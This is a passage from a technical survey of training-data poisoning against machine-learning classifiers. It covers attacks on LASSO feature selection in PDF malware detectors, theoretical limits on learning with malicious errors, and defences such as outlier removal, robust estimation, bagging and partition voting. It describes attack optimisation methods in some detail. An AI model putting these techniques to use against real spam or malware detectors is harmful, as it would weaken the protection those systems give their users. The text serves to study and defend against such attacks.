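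The effect of each penalty is easiest to see if the features are uncorrelated and all have the same scale. Each weight then depends only on λ, ρ and the value it would have without a penalty. For λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the weights are:

| Weight without a penalty | LASSO | Elastic net | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

LASSO applies a penalty of λ per unit of weight, however small the weight, so a feature's weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit by more than λ per unit. Ridge's penalty per unit is almost zero for small weights, so nearly every feature gets a nonzero weight. To select features with ridge, a designer has to keep those with the largest weights and discard the rest.

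In general, LASSO leaves feature *k* out as long as

|(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)) *x*ᵢᵏ| < λ

where *x*ᵢᵏ is the value of the feature in file *i*. This gives a poisoner something to work on. Suppose there are 300 training files, λ is 0.01, and /PageLayout has nothing to do with whether a file is malicious, so that its sum is close to 0. The attacker adds two files that look clearly malicious to the classifier but have the label "harmless". Both contain /PageLayout as often as possible, which gives the feature its maximum value of 1. The classifier's error on each file is about 2, so together they move the sum by about 4. LASSO tolerates only 302 × 0.01, or about 3. Retraining will reduce the errors somewhat, but two files could be enough to get a useless keyword selected.

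### Computing the poisoned files

Xiao and colleagues' attacker looks for the poison file *x*_c that maximises

*W* = (1/*m*) Σ ½(*f*(*x*_j) − *y*_j)² + λΩ(*w*)

The sum runs over the attacker's *m* clean files, while *f* is trained on both those files and the poison. This is the same kind of two-level problem as in the attack on support vector machines, except that the attacker measures damage with the victim's own training criterion. *W* does not specify which features the victim should select.

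As in that attack, differentiating the conditions for the best fit shows how the weights and the constant change with the poison. The result is a linear system:

(*C* + λ*v*) · ∂*w*/∂*x*_c + μ · ∂*b*/∂*x*_c = −*M*/*n*

μᵀ · ∂*w*/∂*x*_c + ∂*b*/∂*x*_c = −*w*ᵀ/*n*

Here μ is the average of the training files' feature vectors, *C* is the average of *xx*ᵀ, and *M* is *x*_c*w*ᵀ + (*f*(*x*_c) − *y*_c)*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The three methods differ only in *v*, which is 0 for LASSO, *I* for ridge and (1 − ρ)*I* for the elastic net.

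LASSO is difficult to handle because |*w*_k| has a corner at zero, where its slope could be anything between −1 and 1. Trying every possible slope would take far too long, but Xiao and colleagues noticed that the conditions for the best fit determine which one applies. They also assumed that these conditions continue to hold smoothly as the poison changes. This assumption fails whenever a weight reaches or leaves zero, which is when LASSO drops or adds a feature. The gradient can lead the attacker towards such a point but doesn't show what happens beyond it.

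The attacker then moves the poison and retrains in turn, much as in the attack on support vector machines, but chooses the steps differently. If a step takes a feature outside its permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker also shortens each step until it increases *W* by enough. (The published pseudocode tests for a decrease, which must be a slip.)

With several poison files, the attacker moves one at a time and cycles through them until *W* hardly changes. This lets the attacker adapt earlier files to later ones, which wouldn't be possible in a simpler attack that finished each file before adding the next.

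Keyword counts must be whole numbers, and following the gradient exactly could give a fraction such as 3.2. The attacker therefore uses the gradient to find the most promising keywords, changes one count at a time in the direction it indicates, and keeps the version with the highest *W*.

### The test on PDF malware

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious PDFs and 5,951 harmless ones. The first 1,000 files contained 114 different keywords, which became the features. They capped each keyword's count at 20 and divided it by 20, because otherwise an attacker could influence training almost without limit by repeating a keyword. They trained each method on 300 files, tested it on 5,000 others, and averaged the results of five runs with different random samples.

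LASSO misclassified about 2% of files when trained without poison. After the attacker added 75 files, or 20% of the final training set, it misclassified about 20%. The elastic net and ridge did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage. An attacker with limited knowledge, who prepared the poison on a different set of 300 files, did about as much damage as one who knew the real training data.

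An attacker could probably build such files. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding objects to a PDF is quite easy, although removing them may corrupt the file. Getting a file mislabeled is harder if an anti-virus program assigns the label. But Xiao and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online detector that asked users to check its verdicts on submitted files and could use their answers to update the classifier. A dishonest user could have supplied both the file and its label.

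### How much did the selection change?

To measure the effect of poisoning on feature selection itself, Xiao and colleagues used an index from Kuncheva's 2007 paper *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. Kuncheva proposed it for a problem that arises without an attacker, which is that forward selection can return different features on each run because it estimates their usefulness from random splits of the data. On a spam data set with 57 features, when each estimate was averaged over 100 splits, all ten runs selected the frequency of the dollar sign first, but the features they added next varied more.

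The index compares two sets of *k* features, chosen from *n*, that have *r* features in common:

*I* = (*rn* − *k*²) / [*k*(*n* − *k*)]

Two sets chosen at random share *k*²/*n* features on average, and the index subtracts this chance overlap. It is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 30 features selected out of 114, chance alone gives an overlap of about 7.9:

| Features in common | Index |
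|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.005 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

If each set contains 50 features, the overlap expected by chance rises to about 22, so a raw count of shared features would make two unrelated selections look quite similar.

Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 and the 50 features with the largest weights before and after poisoning. The index soon fell towards 0 for LASSO and the elastic net, but ridge was more resistant. The researchers report that LASSO's selection became almost random when poison made up less than 5% of the training data, which is at most 15 poisoned files alongside 300 clean ones.

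But a low index doesn't necessarily mean that the new features are worse, because, as Kuncheva notes, many different sets may be about equally good. If two keywords nearly always occur together, LASSO can replace one with the other with almost no loss of accuracy, and the index will still fall. This may be why the selection became nearly random with so little poison, while the error reached 20% only when poison made up a fifth of the data.

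Ties may also have lowered the index. If LASSO gives fewer than 30 features a nonzero weight, features with zero weight, which are ranked arbitrarily, fill the rest of its top 30.

### Random selection is not control

Xiao and colleagues' experiment does not show that attackers "can completely control the selection of reduced feature subsets", as they concluded. An index near 0 means only that the poisoned selection has no more in common with the original than a random one would. To control the selection, an attacker would have to make the victim keep features that the attacker had chosen in advance.

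This difference matters to a malware author who wants to evade the detector later. That author would want the detector to rely on keywords that are easy to add or change, which a random selection may not include. Xiao and colleagues described such an integrity attack but ran only the availability attack, which raises the overall error.

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, came much closer to demonstrating control. Their attacker sorts the features into those to promote, those to suppress and those to leave alone, and then minimises

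½ Σ *h*_k(*w*_k − ν_k)²

where *w*_k is the weight of feature *k* after the attack. For a feature to suppress, ν_k is 0 and *h*_k is positive, so the attacker does best by bringing its weight down to zero. For a feature to promote, *h*_k is negative, which rewards a large weight. For the others, ν_k is the original weight and *h*_k is positive, so any change counts against the attacker. Leaving them alone makes the attack harder to notice. Li and colleagues also dealt with the corner in LASSO's penalty, by replacing the victim's problem with a smooth approximation that they could differentiate.

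In a test on artificial data with 30 records and 50 features, the goal was to promote one randomly chosen feature and suppress another. The attack did both and left the other weights almost unchanged, although it altered only the values LASSO was trained to predict.

They then attacked a model that predicts the octane rating of petrol from measurements at 401 wavelengths of light. LASSO trained on 48 of the 60 samples. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, left two others almost unchanged as intended, and brought in two that LASSO had not originally selected. The share of variation that the model explained in the test samples fell from 97.9% to 69.4%. The attacker had less control here, aiming to promote all the remaining wavelengths but promoting only two.

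Li and colleagues' attacker can see the whole data set and edit every record, within a limit on the total change, while the PDF attacker could only add files. Their study therefore showed that someone who can tamper with existing data can influence which features LASSO selects. It did not show that someone who can only add a few files could do the same.

### Does it help to hide the training data?

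The surrogate data in the PDF test worked so well that keeping the training data secret seems to offer no protection. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) found an exception, also for LASSO. They compared two attackers who know the algorithm and the data distribution and can add the same number of records. One sees the training set before preparing the poison, while the other must submit the poison before the training set is drawn. An attacker wins if the selection changes by even one feature.

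Deng and colleagues proved that, for certain Gaussian data, an attacker who sees the training set is significantly more powerful than one who doesn't. This is probably because, in any particular sample, some useless feature comes close to LASSO's threshold by chance. A small change to the data can then get that feature selected, but only an attacker who has seen the sample knows which feature to target. In their experiments, attacks gradually improved as the attacker learned more of the training set, but on some data sets an attacker who knew 20% of it did hardly better than one who knew none.

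The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Xiao and colleagues added up to 75 poisoned files to a training set of 300 and measured average error and overlap, which an attacker can probably affect with only a typical sample of similar data. Deng and colleagues asked whether a limited amount of poison could change the selection at all. Their result suggests that training data, if kept secret, can to some extent act like a cryptographic key. They mention organisations that train a model together using cryptographic protocols, so that each sees only its own records. A public spam corpus or a well-known malware collection can't serve as a key, because attackers can also obtain it.

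### Is sparsity the weakness?

LASSO did worst, which was surprising because it is popular partly for its reputation for robustness. Xiao and colleagues explained the result in terms of bias and variance. Variance is the part of a model's error that comes from the particular training sample, and bias is the part that would remain on average over many samples. Sparse methods such as LASSO, which keep only a few features, accept more bias in return for less variance. This helps against random noise, but poison pushes the model consistently in one direction and so adds to the bias. They also suggested that ridge spreads its weights more evenly over more features, so each training file has less influence on the selection.

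This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because Xiao and colleagues left measuring bias and variance separately to future work. The difference in error between the three methods was also small. The larger difference in the stability index may have a simpler cause. When two keywords carry the same information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, so a small change in the training data can make it swap them. Ridge gives both a similar weight, so the same change has little effect.

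Their idea about even weights resembles an older one about evasion, that a spammer should have to change more words if a filter's decision depends on many of them about equally. Zhang and colleagues tested the older idea by training 200 linear classifiers and comparing the evenness of each one's weights with the number of changes needed to evade it. The correlation was almost zero, perhaps because evenness doesn't depend on which words occur in messages. Poisoning is a different attack, but this result is a good reason to test the argument from even weights before accepting it.

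The small training set may also have exaggerated the problem. With 300 files for 114 features, or fewer than three files per feature, any method would have trouble telling useful keywords from useless ones. Xiao and colleagues had almost 11,000 files left after extracting the keywords, so they could have repeated the test with several thousand. They did recommend studying how the effect of poison depends on the ratio of files to features.

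Some of the evidence against sparse methods comes from evasion. In the 2014 conference paper *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on 3,172 emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. When spammers disguised their messages, the classifiers typically needed more words to reach their lowest error than they did without an attack. A spammer has many ways to evade a filter that uses few words. If the filter uses "money" but not "cash", or "clearance" but not "claerance", the spammer can swap one for the other.

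Li and Vorobeychik also designed a classifier that accounts in advance for the spammer's response, and gave it the same penalty as LASSO. The more test messages they allowed the spammer to send, the more features this classifier used.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, thought that earlier comparisons of large and small feature sets were unfair because they counted the total number of changes. Changing 4 words out of 10 distorts a message much more than changing 8 out of 100. They found that evading linear classifiers took larger changes relative to the number of features after embedded selection, and argued that this should make disguised inputs easier to detect.

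The right measure depends on who is using it. A spammer who wants the pitch to remain readable cares about how many words must change, and by that measure a small vocabulary helps. Relative distortion matters more to a defender who also checks for unusual messages. Neither measure shows how easily someone could have corrupted the feature selection itself.

### Attempts at secure selection

Xiao and colleagues proposed two directions for defending against poisoning. One was to adapt robust versions of LASSO and other regression methods. The other was to build on feature selection methods that researchers were already designing to resist evasion.

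Zhang and colleagues' wrapper method, one of these, looks for the set of features that maximises accuracy plus a security term, the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade the classifier. They tested it on spam with sets of 100 to 400 words. When the spammer could change up to 20 words, the method caught more spam than ordinary forward selection at every set size, and it was not significantly less accurate without an attack. But 20 changes could still be enough to get almost any spam message through if the spammer knew which words the filter used.

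For malicious PDFs, this method mainly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones, which makes sense because a malware author can easily add keywords but cannot easily remove them. Simulating evasion attacks on every candidate set, as the method requires, takes a lot of computation, but the designer can do this before deploying the detector. The method assumes clean training data. It estimates both the accuracy and the security term from that data, so a poisoner might be able to distort the estimates and make the method choose features that only appear hard to evade.

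Li and Vorobeychik's simpler defence combines interchangeable words into one feature, which records whether a message contains any of them. This often did better than existing methods designed to resist adversaries on one set of emails, but did relatively poorly on another.

Filter methods can also be poisoned, but they need a different kind of attack because they don't train a model whose weights the attacker could differentiate. Suppose a filter method scores each keyword by the difference between the shares of malicious and harmless files that contain it, and the training set has 150 files of each kind. By adding 15 files to one class, an attacker can change a keyword's share in that class by up to 15/165, or about 9 percentage points. The same 15 files can contain dozens of keywords and shift all their scores at once, much as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did with words. Mutual information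 depends on the same counts, so an attacker could distort it similarly.

Attackers can also use feature selection themselves. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes an attack on classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. The attacker ranks features by entropy, by a similar measure called the Gini index, or by SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. The attacker then uses eight important features to build a trigger, a pattern that the poisoned classifier learns to associate with harmless traffic.

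With poison making up only 0.1% of the data, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against one type of classifier. With 1% poison and the entropy ranking, it succeeded 95% of the time. The attack's results were worse and less consistent when the eight features were chosen at random. The classifier's ordinary performance barely changed, so an operator who monitored only that would probably not notice the attack. This attacker gets malicious inputs accepted later, as Xiao and colleagues' malware author wanted to, but without having to change which features the victim selects.

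Researchers are still trying to make sparse selection more stable. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that selects features with a LASSO-like method, and deliberately distort its inputs during training. On images of digits with misleading colours, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible and improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by 4.4%. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to these distortions, which are meant to protect the selection from noise and accidental correlations. The method has not yet been tested against an attacker who adds wrongly labelled examples.

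## Can any learner be protected against corrupted training data?

RONI is suited to spam filters and PCA-GRID to network monitors, but neither shows how much corrupted data a learner could withstand in principle. Theorists studied this question in the 1980s, long before the attacks on SpamBayes, and found a limit that no algorithm can exceed.

### Malicious errors

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) extended the learning framework Valiant had proposed the year before to allow for errors in the examples. In the original framework, the learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown source. It succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error on new examples from the same source is below a chosen level ε. In the 1985 version, each example the learner requests comes from that source with probability 1 − β and from an adversary with probability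 β. The adversary can supply any input and label, including inputs the source never produces.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, expanded in 1993), worked out how much damage this adversary can do. They gave it unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the source and the learner's internal state. Their examples of errors were a teacher's occasional mistakes and malfunctions in transmission equipment. They assumed the worst case because faulty hardware can corrupt data unpredictably.

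In this model, chance determines which examples the adversary may corrupt. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this to distinguish noise from poisoning, where the attacker has a budget and can choose which examples to target. The difference matters little if the attacker can only add examples, as in most of the early attacks. β is then the attacker's share of the final training set.

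### Two truths, one data set

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

The theorem holds however many examples the learner receives and however long it computes. It requires only that the rules the learner considers possible include some that agree on certain inputs and disagree on others. Diochnos gives a simpler version of the proof that needs just two inputs.

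Suppose a firm receives only two different messages. A newsletter, which everyone knows is legitimate, makes up 90% of the mail, and a special offer makes up the other 10%. The offer may be spam, or it may be something the staff signed up for. A filter with an error below 10% has to classify the offer correctly. For every 1,000 honest messages, the adversary adds 100 copies of the offer with the wrong label:

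| Training examples | If the offer is spam | If the offer is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, labelled ham | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| Offer, labelled spam | 100 honest | 100 poisoned |
| Offer, labelled ham | 100 poisoned | 100 honest |

The filter trains on the same 1,100 examples in both cases, so a method that classifies the offer correctly in one case misclassifies it in the other. The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100, or about 9.1%, the share the formula gives for ε = 10%. Collecting more mail does not help, because the proportions stay the same. An adversary with a larger share can use the surplus to send honest examples.

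In this example, the adversary fails if it controls only 5% of the training messages. Out of 1,000 messages, 95 would be copies of the offer with the right label and 50 would be copies with the wrong one, so the filter could classify the offer correctly by using the majority label.

A learner can tolerate somewhat more poison if its rule may give random answers. In *Sample-efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) showed that the limit then becomes 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% for ε = 10%. A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the offer misclassifies half of them on average, which is only 5% of the mail. To force an error of 10%, the adversary needs an ambiguous message that makes up 20% of the mail, and twice as much poison to obscure its label. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational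 Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit in this second form.

### How close can a learner come?

A learner can get close to the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. If one of the available rules is entirely correct, it disagrees only with poisoned examples, which make up a share β of the data. A rule with an error of at least ε disagrees with at least about a share ε of the honest examples, which is (1 − β)ε of all the data. If β is 5% and ε is 10%, the correct rule disagrees with at most 5% of the data and the other with at least about 9.5%, so a moderately large sample is enough to tell them apart.

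For β = 9%, the gap is between 9% and 9.1%, and detecting it takes far more data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the number of examples this method needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance takes about four times as many. Kearns and Li proved that a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements is good enough if β is below ε/4, which leaves a wider margin.

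When 1% of the training data is poisoned, the limit rules out only a guarantee of error below about 1%, and Kearns and Li's margin would allow a guarantee of about 4% error. With that much poison, the attack on SpamBayes made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The comparison is rough because no simple rule classifies all real email correctly, but it suggests that most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns.

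Finding the best rule by trying every one can take far too long, so Kearns and Li also showed how to adapt any efficient learner. The adapted learner runs many times, each time on a fresh sample, so that at least one sample is likely to contain no poison. It then compares the resulting rules on further data. If the original learner needs *s* examples, the adapted one tolerates roughly a log(*s*)/*s* share of poisoned examples. For 1,000 examples that is about 0.7%. At that rate, about one sample in a thousand is clean.

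According to the 2025 survey, improving on this in general seems hard without assumptions about the source. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) and later work gave algorithms for linear classifiers that tolerate more poison if the honest data follow certain regular distributions. For some simple types of rule, such as those that depend only on how many features are present, Kearns and Li found a fast algorithm that reaches the limit. For conjunctions, however, they showed that any fast algorithm that gets close to the limit and outputs a conjunction would improve on the best known approximation for set cover, a classic hard problem in computer science.

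### Learning from one class only

A learner that sees examples of only one class is much easier to mislead. For conjunctions of *n* features and a target error rate of ε, Kearns and Li proved that such a learner can tolerate corruption in less than ε/(*n* − 1) of its training data. With 101 features and ε = 10%, that limit is 0.1%, compared with 9% for a learner that sees both classes.

The proof resembles the attacks on worm signatures. Suppose 101 strings might be essential to a worm, but only one is. Most captured copies contain all 101. Each of the useless strings is missing from about 0.1% of the copies, and the attacker sends enough decoys without the essential string to make it missing equally often. The learner then cannot tell which string the worm needs. Harmless traffic might reveal the essential string, because a request that contains every string except that one is not a worm.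 Kearns and Li therefore stressed that a learner should use examples of both classes if the data may contain errors.

### Why wrong labels alone do less harm

Learners can withstand much more corruption if it affects only the labels and strikes at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way. The standard benign model comes from Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who in 1988 studied a source that flips each label with a fixed probability η below one half. A rule with true error *R* then disagrees with a share

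η + *R*(1 − 2η)

of the labels. If η is 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule with an error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The better rule still comes out ahead, and this is true for any η below one half. The learner pays for the noise with more data. Diochnos's bound on the number of examples contains the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 6 for 30% noise and 100 for 45%.

Diochnos also considers an adversary who may choose whether to flip a label, but only on examples selected at random. This is no harder than random label noise for a learner that minimises disagreements. In the example with the two messages, only a tenth of the adversary's opportunities to flip a label would fall on the special offer, so most copies of it would keep the right label. The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof succeeds by using every opportunity on that one message. ALFA, the label-flip attack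 on support vector machines, could also choose its targets, so the tolerance of nearly 50% does not apply to it.

### Were these results of any use?

Kloft and Laskov thought that this line of work was "not connected to modern learning algorithms". Its guarantees mostly concern learners that search for the rule with the fewest errors. SpamBayes instead combines word scores, a support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, and a centroid detector takes an average. An anomaly detector also has no labels against which to count errors. The proofs use data sources designed to be difficult, such as a firm that receives only two messages, and do not predict how much poisoning would harm a particular filter on ordinary mail.

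This criticism of the guarantees is fair, but the limit applies to any learner that trains on labelled examples, including ones invented later. Designers still need to know why common methods fall so far short of the limit, and part of the answer comes from statistics.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five messages contain 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 links. The mean and the median are both 12. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 1,000, the mean rises to 209.2, while the median stays at 12. If the attacker also replaces the 13 with 1,000, the median is still 12, but replacing a third value moves it to 1,000.

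An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is 50%, while the mean's is close to zero in a large sample because corrupting one value is enough. A related measure is influence, which is how much one additional point changes the estimate. Influence is bounded for the median, but for the mean it grows without limit as the point moves away from the rest of the data. The centroid detector also bounds influence, by not training on points outside its radius.

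Poison can still shift an estimator that has a high breakdown point. If an attacker adds 100 huge values to 1,000 honest ones, the median moves to the 55th percentile of the honest data. For normally distributed data, it shifts by about 0.13 standard deviations. With 900 huge values, it moves to the 95th percentile, a shift of 1.64 standard deviations. The median has not broken down, but a detector that relied on it might be useless.

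Counting disagreements also limits the influence of each training example, because an example counts at most once, however extreme it is. SpamBayes similarly limits how much a message can change the score of each word, but not how much it can change the filter as a whole. This is why the very long messages of the dictionary attack could do so much damage.

### Letting time slices vote

Some defenders tried to remove the poisoned data before training, without changing the learner. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) describes such a method for anomaly detectors. The defender divides a long record of traffic into short slices, for example 300 hours into 100 slices of three hours, and trains a small model on each. The defender then runs every model on all the traffic, removes whatever too many of them flag as abnormal, and trains the final detector on the rest. If an attack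 occurred in two of the slices, the models trained on those slices may miss it, but the other 98 will probably flag it.

Cretu and colleagues' method for cleaning training data works with any anomaly detector and needs no labels. They tested it on recorded web traffic, and detectors trained on the cleaned data caught more attacks than those trained on the original data.

Voting across time slices of the training data works only if attacks are brief. An attacker who sends a little poison every hour can contaminate most of the slices, and so control the vote, without sending much in total. The Boiling Frog attacks on network monitors, which lasted for weeks, would be difficult to remove this way. Cretu and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested comparing models from several sites, on the assumption that an attacker would not have poisoned all of them. The vote can also remove legitimate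 but rare events, such as a monthly backup.

### Bagging

In *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) tried to reduce the effect of poisoned examples without removing them. Bagging trains many classifiers, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, and combines their answers. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and bagging was already known to reduce the influence of outliers. They also used a weighted version that draws examples from sparsely populated regions less often. The results on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector were promising, though the researchers called them preliminary.

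Ordinary bagging gives limited protection, because each sample contains on average the same share of poison as the whole set. With one poisoned image among 101, as in the attack on handwritten digits, about 37% of the classifiers are trained without it. But with 101 attack messages among 10,101, practically every sample contains some. Weighting lowers the share of poison only if the poison lies in sparse regions. An attacker who knows this can place the poisoned examples close together, so their region is no longer sparse.

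### A certificate for outlier removal

Filters that remove outliers were usually tested in experiments but had no guarantee. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attack could do once such a filter had been applied. One of their filters removes examples too far from the centre of their class. Another measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The defender then trains a classifier on the remaining examples.

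Let *F* be the set of examples that would pass the filter, and let *p* be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If the filter removes no clean examples, then

clean loss of the trained model ≤ min over θ of [*L*(θ) + *p* · max over *F* of ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)]

*L*(θ) is the average loss of a model θ on the clean data, and ℓ is its loss on a single example. The bound holds because poison that passes the filter can raise the training loss of any θ to at most *L*(θ) plus *p* times the largest ℓ in *F*. The trained model fits the poisoned data at least as well as θ does, so its loss on the clean data cannot exceed this total. The defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest total, and the same calculation produces an attack that often does nearly as much damage as the bound allows.

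Steinhardt and colleagues found that classifiers for two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, resisted poisoning well even with a simple filter. But for a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

The strongest version of the certificate assumes that the defender knows the true class centres. In practice, the defender has to estimate them from poisoned data, and an attacker can shift the estimates so that more harmful examples pass the filter. The certificate also assumes that training loss predicts test loss well, and that unusual clean examples have little effect on the model.

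### Attacks that get past the cleaning

The same three researchers then attacked filters of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested sanitisation methods that remove examples far from their class centre, far from their neighbours, or with an unusually high training loss, as well as one that uses a decomposition similar to PCA. Older attacks, which took no account of these filters, failed against them. The new ones succeeded with 3% poison:

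| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spam in the Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |

The attacker concentrates the poison in a few places. A filter that looks for isolated points can catch a single odd email, but it leaves in fifty nearly identical ones because they are close neighbours of each other. The attacker also treats the filter's tests as constraints on the bilevel problem and searches only among examples that would pass. Koh and colleagues used three approximations to make the search manageable.

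These results do not contradict the certificate, because the filters learned what was normal from the poisoned data. But they seriously weaken the case for sanitisation by outlier removal, since a filter that stops every known attack may not have been tested against attacks designed to evade it.

### Finding poison that looks normal

Outlier removal has a further problem when examples have many features. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Clean examples then lie about 100 units from the centre, because many small deviations add up (√10,000 = 100). An attacker can put all the poisoned examples at one point 100 units from the centre, and none will be unusually far away. Even if they make up 1% of the data, they shift the mean by 1 unit.

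Taking the median of every feature separately does not solve this. A 1% share of poison shifts each median only slightly, but the attacker can shift all 10,000 medians in the same direction, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of features. Statisticians knew of estimators without this weakness, but computing them took far too long with many features. Efficient alternatives appeared in 2016 in two papers, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, and another by Lai, Rao and Vempala.

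The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues detects poisoned examples by their combined effect on the variance of the data. In the example above, honest data have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the poison raises the variance in its own direction to about 100. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes or down-weights the points furthest out along it, and repeats this until no direction has a suspiciously high variance. Poison that adds no more than 1 to the variance can shift the mean by only about √β, or 0.1 if 1% of the data are poisoned, regardless of the number of features. For normally distributed data, the guarantee is stronger, with an error almost proportional to β.

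The PCA traffic monitor did the opposite, taking the directions of greatest variation to be normal. The guarantee depends on knowing roughly how much honest data should vary. If honest traffic itself had a variance of 100 in some direction, the algorithm could mistake it for an attack.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses the idea to protect classifiers during training. It examines each training example's gradient, which shows how the example would change the model's parameters, and removes examples whose combined effect is unusually large in one direction. On a spam data set with 1% poison, the resulting filter had an error rate of 7.4%, well below the 13.4% to 20.5% of other defences but more than double the 3% achieved without poison.

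All these methods need most of the training data to be genuine. Barreno and colleagues doubted that a learner could learn anything useful if the attacker could change all the training data at will. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied cases where most of the data may be poisoned but some is genuine. If the data form three equally large clusters and only one is genuine, the learner cannot tell from the data which one it is. But it can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A defender with a few trusted examples could then pick the right one.

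### Votes that the attacker cannot buy cheaply

Robust estimators rely on assumptions about honest data that are hard to justify for images or text. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids these assumptions by again using many small models. The defender splits the training set into separate parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation based on each example's content, then trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Unlike in bagging, each example appears in only one part, so an added example can change at most one vote.

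Suppose 1,000 models vote on how to label an image, with 700 votes for "cat" and 300 for "dog". Each poisoned example can change one "cat" vote to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. An attacker therefore needs at least 200 poisoned examples to produce a tie, whatever those examples contain. This certificate covers one prediction and holds for any learning algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data, including a neural network.

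In theory, the defence would have limited the attack on SpamBayes. If the firm had divided its 10,000 messages among 250 filters, the 101 attack messages could have reached at most 101 of them. The other 149 could still have outvoted those filters on a given message if no more than 23 of the 149 misclassified it. But each filter would have had only 40 uncorrupted messages to learn from, and would probably have been as unstable as the small filters in the first test of RONI.

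The same trade-off appears in Levine and Feizi's results. On handwritten digits, they could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples, or about 0.8% of the 60,000 training images. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which are harder to classify, they could do so against only nine, or about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. Later refinements of the voting scheme have raised the share of certifiable images, but usually by only a few percentage points.

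In 2022 Wang, Levine and Feizi suggested that this reflects a general limit. Under their Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a learner needs *n* clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. For a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, that is about 0.1% of the training set. Kearns and Li's adapted learner, which relied on drawing a sample without poison, tolerated about 0.7% for the same task. Both figures are well below the 9% in the two-message example. A certificate for a single prediction has to hold even if the attacker aims all the poison at that input, while Kearns and Li's limit concerns the average error over all inputs.

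## Have deployed systems been poisoned, and are language models exposed in the same way?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on recorded data or in simulations. Attackers have also tried to poison deployed systems, but the companies that reported this rarely published what the attackers achieved. The clearest case of harm involved antivirus software, and the company corrected the problem within eight hours.

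### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview of defences against abuse at Google, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Huang and colleagues had expected spam to be mislabelled as "ham" mainly at services like Gmail, where anyone can open an account. Bursztein did not say whether any of the attempts got more spam delivered.

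He recommended limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, and comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic before launch. He also recommended requiring the new classifier to label a hand-picked "golden" data set correctly. This last check is like RONI but tests the whole model instead of each message, so it would probably also miss a focused attack.

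Bursztein also counted false ratings as poisoning. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Apple's and Google's app stores. He did not report how far the app fell. This is poisoning in the strict sense only if the stores use ratings to train a model, rather than just averaging them. False ratings are hard to detect from their content because there is no correct answer to compare an opinion with.

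### Doctored files at Microsoft

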